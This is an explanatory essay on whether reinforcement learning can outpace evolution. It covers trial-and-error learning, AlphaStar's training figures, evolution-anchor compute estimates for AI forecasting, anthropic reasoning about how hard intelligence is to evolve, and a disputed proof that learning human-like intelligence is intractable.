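# Whether reinforcement learning can run far faster than evolution, and whether AI development can speed up with it

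## What it means for learning to be faster than evolution

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a high score. Evolution by natural selection also works by trial and error, and it is the only process that has so far produced a human mind, which took hundreds of millions of years from the first nervous systems. People who try to forecast artificial intelligence therefore often use evolution as a reference point, but they disagree about what it shows. Some treat the resources evolution used as a guide to what developers will need. Others think engineers can do the same job with a tiny fraction of them. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "faster", because a learner can take little calendar time and still need a very large number of attempts.

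### Two kinds of trial and error

In evolution, mutation and recombination produce new genomes regardless of whether the changes would help. Organisms grow from these genomes, and reproductive success serves as the score, so genes whose carriers leave more surviving offspring become more common. Genes pass to the next generation, but most of what an animal learns during its life dies with it, apart from what others pick up by example or, among humans, by teaching.

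In reinforcement learning (RL), a policy is the rule by which a system picks an action in each situation. In current systems, the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network gives each possible action a probability, so its behaviour can vary between attempts at the same task. One complete attempt, from start to reward, is called a rollout, and the reward is a number, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training changes the parameters and keeps the changes.

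The two processes differ most in how a score becomes a change. Selection alters only how many copies of a variant exist. Most modern RL methods compute a gradient, which gives the direction and relative amount to nudge every parameter so as to raise the expected reward fastest. In the simplest policy gradient method, the update after taking action *a* in situation *s* is

θ ← θ + α (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

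Here θ stands for the parameters, π(a | s) for the probability the policy gave to that action, R for the reward that followed, b for the reward the system had predicted, and α for a small step size. The update adjusts every parameter to make the action more likely if the reward beat the prediction, and less likely if it fell short. Natural selection has no counterpart to the ∇ term, because a mutation happens first and only how well its carriers survive and reproduce shows whether it helped. Evolution is an RL algorithm on a broad definition, with the genome as policy and reproductive success as reward, but not on a narrower one, since nobody designed the reward and nothing computes a gradient.

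Before RL, large language models go through a different kind of learning called pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The text contains the right answer at every step, so pretraining involves no trial and error. RL then starts from a network that has already learned a good deal.

### Inner and outer loops

Machine learning can be compared with two biological processes, evolution and the learning a person does within a lifetime. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) separates them with two terms from research on "learning to learn". The inner loop is learning within one lifetime or training run, and the outer loop is the search for a better learner across many lifetimes or runs. Griffiths, like most writers on the subject, assigns evolution to the outer loop and individual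 learning to the inner loop.

His example is a method called Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, which looks for starting parameters from which a network picks up new tasks quickly. For a task *t* with error Lₜ, the inner loop takes one gradient step from the shared starting point θ:

φₜ = θ − α ∇Lₜ(θ)

The outer loop then chooses θ to minimize the total error after that step, which is the sum of Lₜ(φₜ) over all the tasks. It finds a starting point from which a little learning improves performance a lot, rather than a solution to the tasks themselves. In the biological version, θ is roughly the newborn's brain and φ the adult's.

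The outer loop gives a learner its prior, the set of assumptions it starts with, which determines how much it must still learn from data. Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, describes three such levels of learning: evolution provides things like intuitive physics, a lifetime teaches the general structure of a kind of task (how to get around a city), and the fastest level handles the case at hand (finding one restaurant in a new city). She also describes an early experiment in which monkeys were shown two new objects every six trials, only one of which brought a reward. The best policy is to guess on the first trial and use the result to choose on the rest. The monkeys learned this policy only after seeing many different objects. By the end of the experiment they could learn which new object to choose in a single trial, so whether they count as fast learners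 depends on whether the timing includes their earlier training.

Learning and evolution also affect each other. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) summarises the Baldwin effect, in which abilities that individuals at first had to learn are gradually built into the genome, because selection favours individuals born closer to the useful behaviour. Learning can thereby lead evolution to forms it would probably not have found alone, which makes it hard to account for the two separately.

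It is less settled whether a machine's training run corresponds to evolution or to learning within a lifetime. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, describes the popular parallel, in which evolution edits the brain's algorithm much as gradient descent edits a game-playing policy in small steps. He prefers to compare the genome to the program's code, lifetime learning to the training run, and the adult to the trained agent, so that the engineers who wrote the code correspond to evolution. Griffiths instead argues that a machine learning from scratch solves in one go a problem that evolution and individual learning split between them, with evolution doing the equivalent of pretraining. The same training run may therefore be compared with evolution, with one lifetime's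 learning, or with both together, and which process is faster can depend on the comparison.

An inner learning process can improve faster than the outer process that produced it. Human capabilities grew enormously in a very short time by evolutionary standards. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope describes and rejects an argument that AI training will likewise produce an inner process that improves much faster than the training does. Whether or not that argument is right, people who learn from one another already gain abilities faster than natural selection can supply them.

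### Four yardsticks

Counting trials is usually a more informative way to compare the speed of RL and evolution than measuring calendar time. For RL, this means counting rollouts or hours of experience. For evolution, it can mean counting generations or individual organisms, and the number of organisms is far larger because each generation tests a whole population at once. A learner that needs little data or experience to reach a given skill has high sample efficiency.

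A third measure is total computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for a database of AI models, uses the same unit for training runs. Applying this measure to evolution means estimating how much computing all those nervous systems did. One of the four views below relies on such an estimate, called the "evolution anchor".

The last yardstick is information, measured in bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. The result of a contest that can only be won or lost provides at most one bit, however long the contest lasted. Biologists can similarly ask how many bits selection can add to a genome per generation.

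These measures can diverge because a developer can trade one for another. Running many copies at once reduces calendar time but not the number of trials. Reusing old experience reduces the number of trials but requires more computation for each. How to count trials is also open to dispute. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and shogi, trained on some 40 million games against itself. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Byrnes argues that this number would remain important for understanding the system even if nearly all of those games could have taken place inside a learned model of the rules, "in its head". Someone whose real trials are expensive would reasonably care more about the few that had to take place outside the model.

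### AlphaStar, a worked example

In 2019, the AI company DeepMind built AlphaStar, a system that plays StarCraft II. In this war game, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, typically for about ten minutes. AlphaStar remains a good example because most of the numbers are public.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained networks to imitate the moves in 971,000 human games. That alone put their system, AlphaStar, above 84% of human players. Twelve agents then played in a league for 44 days, using a policy gradient method to learn from match results (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win) plus some extra rewards for following human strategies. The final agents were rated above 99.8% of ranked players.

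The often-repeated figure of 13,300 years of self-play is not in the paper. It comes from the LessWrong essay that Byrnes was answering, which derives it from the paper's technical details. Each agent's learner processed about 50,000 steps per second and used all data twice, which leaves about 25,000 new steps. An average step covered 0.369 seconds of play. For twelve agents over 44 days:

12 × 25,000 × 0.369 s × (44 × 86,400) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹¹ s ≈ 13,300 years

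That is the league's total, and a single agent's share is about 1,100 years. DeepMind did publish a per-agent figure for an earlier version. *AlphaStar* (2019), the January announcement, reports up to 200 years of play per agent in 14 days. That version beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0, though it played only one of the game's three races, on one map, and did not have to move a camera to see its units.

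According to the LessWrong essay, a person can become competitive in well under a year of play. "Competitive" is a lower bar than the top 0.2%, so the comparison somewhat favors people. The figures below use a full year as the upper limit on human playing time and assume ten minutes per game.

| Yardstick | AlphaStar league | Human player |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 44 days | Up to three years, at eight hours a day |
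| Experience | 13,300 years (1,100 per agent) | Under 1 year |
| Games | About 700 million (58 million per agent) | Under 53,000 |
| Computation | 6 × 10²² to 2 × 10²³ FLOP | Unknown |
| Bits from match results, at most | About 10⁹ | Under 10⁵ |

AlphaStar learned StarCraft in less calendar time than a human player, but it used over ten thousand times as much experience (over a thousand times as much for a single agent). Each agent had 16,000 matches running at once and drew roughly 9,200 seconds of new play from them per second. If all the matches were running and supplying data, each advanced at little more than half of normal speed, slower than a game played by a person at home. The league learned quickly because it ran 192,000 games at the same time and pooled each agent's experience into one set of parameters. Griffiths points out that brains cannot merge what they have learned in this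 way. He estimates that a human life contains significantly less than a million hours of experience, while one AlphaStar agent had nearly ten million hours of StarCraft.

The comparison is less certain when measured in computation. In the comments on *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Robi Rahman revises an earlier estimate of 2 × 10²³ FLOP to 6 × 10²², arguing that it confused processor chips with the boards that carry several of them. For each agent, Vinyals and colleagues describe sixteen eight-core devices to play the games and a 128-core learner, which is equivalent to 32 eight-core devices in total. These devices look more like boards than chips, which favours the higher estimate. Nobody knows how many FLOP a brain's activity is equivalent to. If it is 10¹⁵ per second, a figure chosen only for illustration, a year of play takes about 3 × 10²² FLOP. The human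 lead over the league then shrinks from a factor of more than ten thousand to between two and seven, and a higher figure for the brain could eliminate it.

The bits row also needs care, because AlphaStar learned from much more than match results. In a reduced test with one map and one pairing of races, an agent trained without any human data reached a rating of 149, compared with 0 for a bot that never acts and 418 for the game's built-in "Very Easy" bot. With full use of human data, the rating was 1,540. The 971,000 recorded human games amount to only about 18 years of play, a tiny amount compared with the 13,300 years of self-play, but the self-play depended on them. Human beginners also have a head start, since they already have eyes, hands and years of practice at pursuing goals.

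Calendar time is no barrier in a simulator that can run thousands of copies at once. The open questions are how many trials and how much computation learning takes, how general the results are, since AlphaStar learned only one game from all that play, and how fast learning can be on tasks that nobody can simulate well. A field trial of a crop, for example, takes a season. Some tasks in computing are slow too. Testing whether a new training method works on large models may require training a large model with it.

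### Lower and upper bounds

These arguments use evolution as either a lower bound, meaning that learning requires at least a certain amount, or an upper bound, meaning that it need not require more. The two are easy to confuse, as AlphaStar shows. It reached Grandmaster level with 13,300 years of self-play, in addition to human games, so that much self-play is enough. This does not show that so much is necessary, and human players are evidence that it is not.

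Evolution's record likewise shows that a blind search of a certain size was sufficient once. Treating that size as a lower bound requires an extra premise, such as that evolution searched efficiently or that designers have no good shortcuts. Even the upper bound is uncertain, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study the question. This selection effect could hide how lucky the search was, and a second search of the same size might fail. The estimate must include the environment's contribution as well as the brains'.

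There are four competing views of the evidence. The most cautious is that developers may have to repeat something close to evolution's search, with nearly as much computation, because no one has demonstrated a shortcut to general intelligence. Byrnes and others reply that designers can skip most of that search by working out the principles of a good learning algorithm and writing it directly. A third view is that fast learners, whether children or language models, rely on what evolution and culture already learned, so counting only their own trials leaves out a very large number in the past. Finally, some people think the pace depends mostly on feedback from the real world, because even a fast learner has to wait for an experiment to finish.

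## The view that evolution's cost may have to be paid again

The cautious view of AI development starts from the fact that only evolution is known to have produced human intelligence from none at all. Language models are no exception, since they learned from text that people wrote. Evolution is therefore the only complete example of how much it takes to produce general intelligence, so anyone who expects AI development to take much less should be able to explain why.

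Existing systems give this view some support. The AlphaStar league used more than ten thousand times a human player's experience to master one game, so its designers had evidently not found whatever lets people learn from so little. Evolution did find it, but the failures along the way left almost no record, so engineers who study a finished brain cannot easily tell which of its features evolved quickly and which took most of the time. On a moderate version of the view, until somebody demonstrates a shortcut, forecasters should keep some probability on developers needing as much search as evolution did.

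The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both argued that if blind evolution could produce human minds, engineers should be able to do so before long. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguished two versions of this argument. In the first, evolution's success shows that the problem cannot be extremely difficult, whatever method engineers use. In the second, engineers could rerun evolution on fast enough computers. To judge the second version, Shulman and Bostrom had to estimate how much computation a rerun would take.

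### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate

An evolutionary algorithm produces variants of a program, tests them and keeps the best. Testing usually takes far more computation than producing the variants. Testing a candidate brain would plausibly require simulating it as it develops, learns and acts, so Shulman and Bostrom count neurons rather than organisms.

They ignore everything before the first nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago, because engineers have electricity and need not reinvent the chemistry of the cell. This leaves out the great majority of living things, since there are 4–6 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar single-celled organisms today, but only about 10¹⁹ insects. The choice is open to dispute, because Eric Baum, whose work they cite, argues that some developments relevant to AI came earlier, including the way the genome organises information.

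The neuron count starts with insects. A fruit fly has about 10⁵ neurons and a honeybee just under 10⁶, while many smaller insects may have only a few thousand. If every insect had as many as a fruit fly, a deliberately generous assumption, insects would have 10²⁴ neurons. Multiplying by ten to include birds, reptiles, mammals, small crustaceans and other animals brings the total to 10²⁵. Before agriculture, there were fewer than 10⁷ humans with under 10¹¹ neurons each, so they accounted for less than a ten-millionth of the total.

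To fit a billion years of evolution into a one-year run, the computer must simulate these neurons a billion times faster than real time. The required speed is therefore

10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × (FLOP per second to simulate one neuron in real time)

The last term depends on how much of a neuron's behaviour matters. The paper gives the computation needed for several kinds of model, and multiplying out the terms gives the following speeds.

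| Neuron model | FLOP per second per neuron | FLOP per second for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1,200,000 | 10⁴⁰ |
| Detailed model with many compartments per neuron | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

The published range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper end is consistent with the inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too small. It would require each neuron to use only a thousandth of an operation per second, far less than the least demanding model on the list uses.

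The correction slightly strengthens the paper's conclusion. The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and ordinary computers had recently become ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years. At that pace, reaching 10³¹ would take a century, and reaching 10³⁴ about 120 years. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a straightforward rerun of evolution was infeasible even if hardware kept improving for a hundred years.

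The estimate leaves out two large factors: the computation needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings, which evolution didn't have to simulate, and the savings from skipping the much of natural selection that had nothing to do with intelligence. The paper suggests that these savings could be 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, but says there is no good basis for choosing among these figures. The possible savings are thus even less certain than the estimate, which already spans ten orders of magnitude. Anyone who treats the estimate as a real constraint is mostly making a judgment about how much computation could be saved.

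### Cotra's evolution anchor

The best-known version of the estimate comes from *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report Ajeya Cotra released in 2020. Cotra wanted to know when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning software with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. According to Epoch AI's summary, the framework treats computation as the key bottleneck. It compares the computation developers can afford with six guesses about how much they will need, each based on biology. One guess is the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, and the largest is the evolution anchor.

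Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out Cotra's inputs. Neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, some 10²¹ animals with neurons were alive at any one time, and the average one did about as much computing as a nematode, a tiny roundworm, at 10⁴ FLOP per second. Then:

10¹⁶ s × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Later accounts differ on this number. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives 10⁴⁵, but Cotra's own inputs multiply to 10⁴¹.

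Cotra's figure is a total, whereas Shulman and Bostrom's figures are the speeds needed to finish in a year. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so their corrected range corresponds to between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. The low end is almost the same as Cotra's figure because Cotra's animals together perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second, and so do 10²⁵ neurons at one operation per second each. The remaining factor of three arises because Cotra rounds a billion years to 10¹⁶ seconds, when it is closer to 3 × 10¹⁶. The agreement holds only for the kind of neuron model that needs the least computation. With Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, the same billion years would take about 4 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

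GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Even the anchor, the smaller number, is equivalent to a billion billion such training runs.

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a 10% weight in the forecast and set aside another 10% for the possibility that all six anchors were far too low. The report treated evolution's computation as a soft upper bound, on the grounds that human-designed methods should be at least as efficient as natural selection. The cautious view also requires that they not be *much* more efficient, which Cotra's model did not assume. In that model, the evolution anchor halved every two years as methods improved, until it had fallen by about five orders of magnitude, to around 10³⁶ FLOP by 2100.

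Ahuja and Schmidt collected criticisms of the anchor and how each would change the estimate. Several critics think it is too low because it counts only the computation inside nervous systems. Jennifer Lin points out that a rerun would also need a complex environment, a range of possible brain designs to search through, and simulated bodies to connect the brains to the environment. Nuño Sempere estimated that the environment would add between 5 × 10²⁷ and at least 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is negligible next to 10⁴¹. Another critic estimated that simulating every molecule on Earth would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP.

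These figures are so far apart because nobody knows how detailed a world must be before intelligence can evolve in it. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world that might work, then gave up. They also noticed that an answer would have defeated the purpose of the anchor, which is meant to rest on what evolution used rather than on speculation about what might be enough.

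Estimates of evolution's computation can also be checked against the energy available. Ege Erdil calculated that the energy the Earth receives from the Sun could have powered 10⁴⁵ FLOP at the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for an elementary operation on information. Living things compute far less efficiently, so Ahuja and Schmidt substituted the efficiency of the human brain, which gave 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Using the energy consumption of the whole body instead gave 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. They regard these as upper limits, since most organisms turn energy into computation less efficiently than people do.

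Taken literally, the lower figure means that Cotra's estimate is five times too high. That difference hardly matters, because the choice of neuron model alone can change the estimate by ten orders of magnitude. The lower figure is more useful as a sign that 10⁴¹ is not absurdly low for the computing that nervous systems did, but it does not show how much a designed search would need. Marius Hobbhahn accepted the number but thought the anchor deserved a weight of only 3%, because he considered evolutionary algorithms very inefficient.

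### Whether Earth was lucky

All these estimates cover only Earth, where evolution succeeded in producing intelligence. If intelligence evolves on only one suitable planet in a million, a developer who reran Earth's history once would almost certainly fail to produce it. The expected computation needed for one success would be a million times higher, or about 10⁴⁷ FLOP. This is the largest correction for luck that Erdil suggested, but the true factor could be larger.

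Shulman and Bostrom describe two extremes. Under "non-hard intelligence", a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life eventually produce them. Under "hard intelligence", workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces such brains. In both cases, everyone who asks which is true lives on a planet that did produce them, and philosophers disagree about how to reason from this selection effect.

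The disagreement is clearest in a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

One approach uses the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which observers reason as if they were randomly drawn from all observers of a certain kind, called the reference class. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so learning that you are in one of those rooms makes the odds 100 to 1 for heads. The other approach adds the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so the odds are 100 to 1 for tails before you learn your room number. Learning that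 you are in one of the first ten rooms exactly cancels this advantage, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

SSA and SIA lead to very different conclusions about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. If the reference class under SSA is "evolved intelligent beings", the fact that humans evolved is no evidence about the difficulty, because all members of that class would find that evolution produced their ancestors, however hard it was. SIA multiplies the odds that intelligence is not hard to evolve by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because so many more planets would then contain observers like us. This would outweigh the biological evidence even if that evidence favoured the hard view by a trillion trillion to one.

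For a believer in SIA, then, the amount of evolution it took to produce intelligence on Earth is a fairly good guide to how much a second attempt would need. However, humans appeared late in Earth's history, which counts against intelligence being *very* easy to evolve, and intelligence could still be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. The argument from SIA also uses almost no evidence from biology, and SIA has other consequences that many people find hard to accept. For example, anyone who gives even the slightest probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must, under SIA, become certain of it. Those who reject SIA for this reason have to look at the evolutionary record instead.

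#### Animals that became clever separately

The selection effect guarantees that observers will find every necessary step in their own ancestry, but other lineages need not have taken the same steps. If an ability evolved several times independently, it was probably not very hard to evolve, at least from the point where the lineages separated.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large brains, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. A captive crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, are another case. Shulman and Bostrom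 take this as evidence that there was no very improbable step between the first nervous systems and brains of roughly this level.

The evidence is incomplete on both sides. All of these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so comparing them can't show whether evolution needed extraordinary luck before their lineages split. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that a shared ancestor already had. There is also no second example of a species advancing from the intelligence of a crow or elephant to that of a human. This does not prove that the advance is hard, because the first species to make it may prevent others from following, and humans have outlived all other hominins.

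Shulman's slides for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) list three remaining possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a flatworm-like ancestor, it may require a hard step beyond the level of chimpanzees and crows, or the ancestor's brain may have been unusually easy to extend, a piece of luck that few planets would have. In the third case, AI developers who copy the general layout of animal nervous systems already benefit from some of that luck.

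#### The timing of hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter based an argument on how late intelligence appeared on Earth. It took over four billion years to evolve, and the Sun will make the planet uninhabitable in somewhat more than one billion. The typical time needed to evolve intelligence has no obvious connection to the lifetime of a star, so it would more naturally be much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, most civilisations would have appeared early in their planets' histories, unlike ours. Carter concluded that it is probably much longer and that intelligence is therefore rare.

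The same reasoning limits the number of rare events. Call a step "hard" if it would usually take longer than the planet's whole habitable period, T. The chance of completing *n* such steps in sequence by time *t* grows as *tⁿ*. Among the few planets that succeed, the share that have finished by time *t* is therefore

(t / T)ⁿ

If there were many hard steps, most successful planets would finish just before time ran out, but Earth finished with roughly a fifth of its time left. With seven hard steps, the formula puts the chance of finishing at least that early at 0.8⁷, or about 21%, which matches a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson that Shulman and Bostrom report. Seven steps are therefore plausible, but hundreds are not. The model also implies that probably no more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

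The timing of evolution's steps is very weak evidence of how hard each one was. Hanson compares the situation to someone who has an hour to pick several locks by trial and error, when only the successes are reported. In those rare successful hours, a lock that normally takes a million years will have been opened about as quickly as one that normally takes ten hours. A single step could therefore account for nearly all of the improbability. How much trial and error it would take to rerun evolution depends on the combined improbability of the steps, which this method cannot measure.

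The method can suggest where the difficulty lies. A hard step in the origin of life or of complex cells would make intelligent aliens rare but wouldn't make AI harder to develop. Only improbable steps in the evolution of brains would make AI harder, and neither the evidence from animals nor the timing suggests that there were many. Under SSA, Shulman and Bostrom find the evidence mixed, with perhaps moderate support for the idea that evolving intelligence was not exceptionally hard. That seems fair, though the origin of neurons remains an obvious candidate for an improbable step that the evidence doesn't reveal.

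### A claimed proof that learning is intractable

None of the estimates so far is a true lower bound. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have established one by proving that no method, present or future, can feasibly learn human-like intelligence from data.

Their argument imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia can draw unlimited perfect examples of human behaviour, each consisting of a situation *s* and something a person might do in it. The examples come from a distribution called D. Any learning method is allowed, and the task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance:

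Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here Bₛ is the set of things people might do in situation *s*, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and *n* is the length of the description of the situation. The margin ε(n) may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The method may sometimes fail, as long as its chance of success also does not shrink too fast.

The proof compares this task with a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver sees strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and must decide whether some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. The solver knows that one of the two is true. Shuichi Hirahara's work from 2022 implies that the puzzle is intractable, meaning that the effort required grows extremely fast as the strings get longer. Like nearly all results of this kind, this result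 depends on the widely believed but unproven assumption that some problems whose answers are easy to check are hard to solve (roughly, P ≠ NP).

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Someone could feed it the labelled strings and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect predictor would have to exist, and if repeated attempts all failed, there would probably be none. The method would therefore solve an intractable puzzle efficiently, which is a contradiction, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists. They regard this result as a lower bound on the difficulty real engineers face, because those engineers have worse data than Dr. Ingenia. They say any AI system built in the next few decades would be "at best" a decoy.

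Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in the step where the strings go into the learning method. Dr. Ingenia's method had to work on human behaviour, but the puzzle's strings can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, and the method may fail on those strings. The proof uses the letter D for both distributions, and it works only if they are the same.

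The mathematics doesn't refer to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection. The same argument would then show that no computer can learn to label those photographs, but neural networks learned to do so in 2012. Guerzhoy adds that the argument would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

The proof does establish that no efficient method can learn *every* distribution of this kind, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. But human behaviour is far from arbitrary. A person playing chess follows the rules, and the scenes people see have regular structure. A learner whose prior suits such patterns may do well on them even though it would fail on random puzzles. Convolutional networks, for example, became good at recognising photographs because their design builds in assumptions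 about images.

A defender could answer that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones designed to be unlearnable, such as the scrambling functions used in cryptography. Human behaviour would then include the hard cases. Guerzhoy doubts this, because people have limited working memory and need pen and paper for long calculations. Including the written steps in the data makes the calculation easier to learn, and if somebody removes them, the problem is hard for the uninteresting reason that the steps are missing.

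The objection defeats the proof, but it does not show that learning human-like intelligence is easy, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it does. Even a repaired proof would be a poor guide to the compute required, because intractability describes how effort grows as problems get larger. It does not give a figure such as 10⁴¹ FLOP for a problem of a given size. The theorem is also about imitating people, and a system could be extremely capable without choosing the same actions that people would, as chess programs already are.

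Evolution also poses a difficulty for claims of this kind. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, considers someone who believes that human language is the product of physical processes but that no physical process could tractably produce beings capable of it. Since the Earth did produce such beings, this person must accept either that P = NP, in which case the problem was tractable all along, or that human evolution was an exponentially unlikely event that a selection effect makes look ordinary. Guerzhoy thinks doubting P ≠ NP is clearly more reasonable.

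The choice is less clear under SSA. In a large enough universe, even exponentially unlikely events happen somewhere, and only planets where intelligence evolved would have observers to notice it. A sceptic can therefore keep the intractability claim by accepting that intelligence is hard to evolve. But Earth's history would then provide no usable estimate of the computation required, because the 10⁴¹ FLOP used here would have been enough only through extraordinary luck.

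### How the forecast had fared by 2026

Cotra's model put the median date for transformative AI in the early 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten, that now looks about twenty years too late, and most of the error has a single cause. Astral Codex Ten relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the assumptions in Cotra's model and in Tom Davidson's updated version with data from Epoch AI.

The comparison uses "effective compute", which multiplies the physical computation in a training run by the improvement in how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, the product of 3.6-fold growth in physical computation and a 3.0-fold gain from better algorithms. The two 3.6 figures match by coincidence. Their forecasts for spending and chip prices were close, but they expected algorithms to improve by about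 30% a year, and the real figure was 200%.

Algorithms therefore account for roughly three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale, though physical computation contributed slightly more than half of the growth. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model. The estimate came mainly from one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Later research found much faster gains on difficult tasks than on easy ones like image recognition. With the newer numbers, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030.

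This record mainly tests how fast the supply of computation grows, and is much less informative about the anchors, which describe how much is needed. Astral Codex Ten reports that discarding every anchor except a human brain that plans over hours or days barely changes the estimates, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. The evolution anchor mattered mostly for the probability of very late dates, and a forecast's median cannot show whether that probability was too high.

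Faster growth does make the anchor look less remote. Starting from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020, effective compute would reach 10⁴¹ in the early 2050s at the expected rate, but around 2038 at the observed rate. This extrapolation is mechanical and probably unrealistic. It would require a single training run with about five billion times GPT-3's physical computation, along with a 200-million-fold algorithmic gain. Cotra had allowed the evolution anchor a gain of at most about 100,000-fold. The improvements were also measured on today's neural networks, and nobody knows whether they would reduce the computation needed to simulate evolution.

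AI systems have meanwhile become highly capable with far less compute. Six years of growth at the observed rate brings effective compute to about 10²⁹ FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude below the anchor. Astral Codex Ten cites measurements by the evaluation group METR in which AI systems handled tasks that take people hours and came close to handling tasks that take a day. This is strong evidence that developers can get a great deal of useful ability without repeating evolution's search. It is weaker evidence about how much compute intelligence requires from scratch, because these systems learned from an enormous quantity of human writing, and their training compute does not include the evolution that produced the writers.

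## The view that designers can skip most of evolution's search

Many people think that most of natural selection's search was wasted. If so, the evolution anchor is a poor guide to how much computation it will take to develop AI. On this view, evolution was slow for reasons that do not apply to engineers, who can choose a goal, record what failed and copy what worked.

Moravec compared intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before people managed it, and he thought the existence of several intelligent animals should give engineers the same confidence. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he suggested that cultural and technological evolution might completely replace the much slower DNA-based kind. Chalmers's version starts from the premise that evolution produced human intelligence by ordinary mechanical means.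 Few scientists dispute that, so the argument depends on the inference that engineers can produce intelligence because evolution did.

Shulman and Bostrom report that in 2008 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, thought people could repeat evolution's progress in far less time and with less computation, partly because only the period since the first nervous systems matters. He also saw promise in selecting candidates with tests that measure only intelligence and reward each small improvement.

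In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes expects AI developers to work out principles, build things and test them, as engineers have always done. The Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds, and nobody developed aircraft by breeding generations of flying machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, goes furthest, denying that the amount of computation evolution used is any use for estimating how much engineers will need.

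### Where natural selection wasted its effort

Shulman and Bostrom list ways in which natural selection was an inefficient method of producing intelligence. Perhaps the most important is that selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, and intelligence is only one of many traits that can help. Greater intelligence can even reduce the number of offspring, because a larger brain uses more energy and may take longer to mature. An engineer can score candidates on intelligence alone and pay for the electricity they use.

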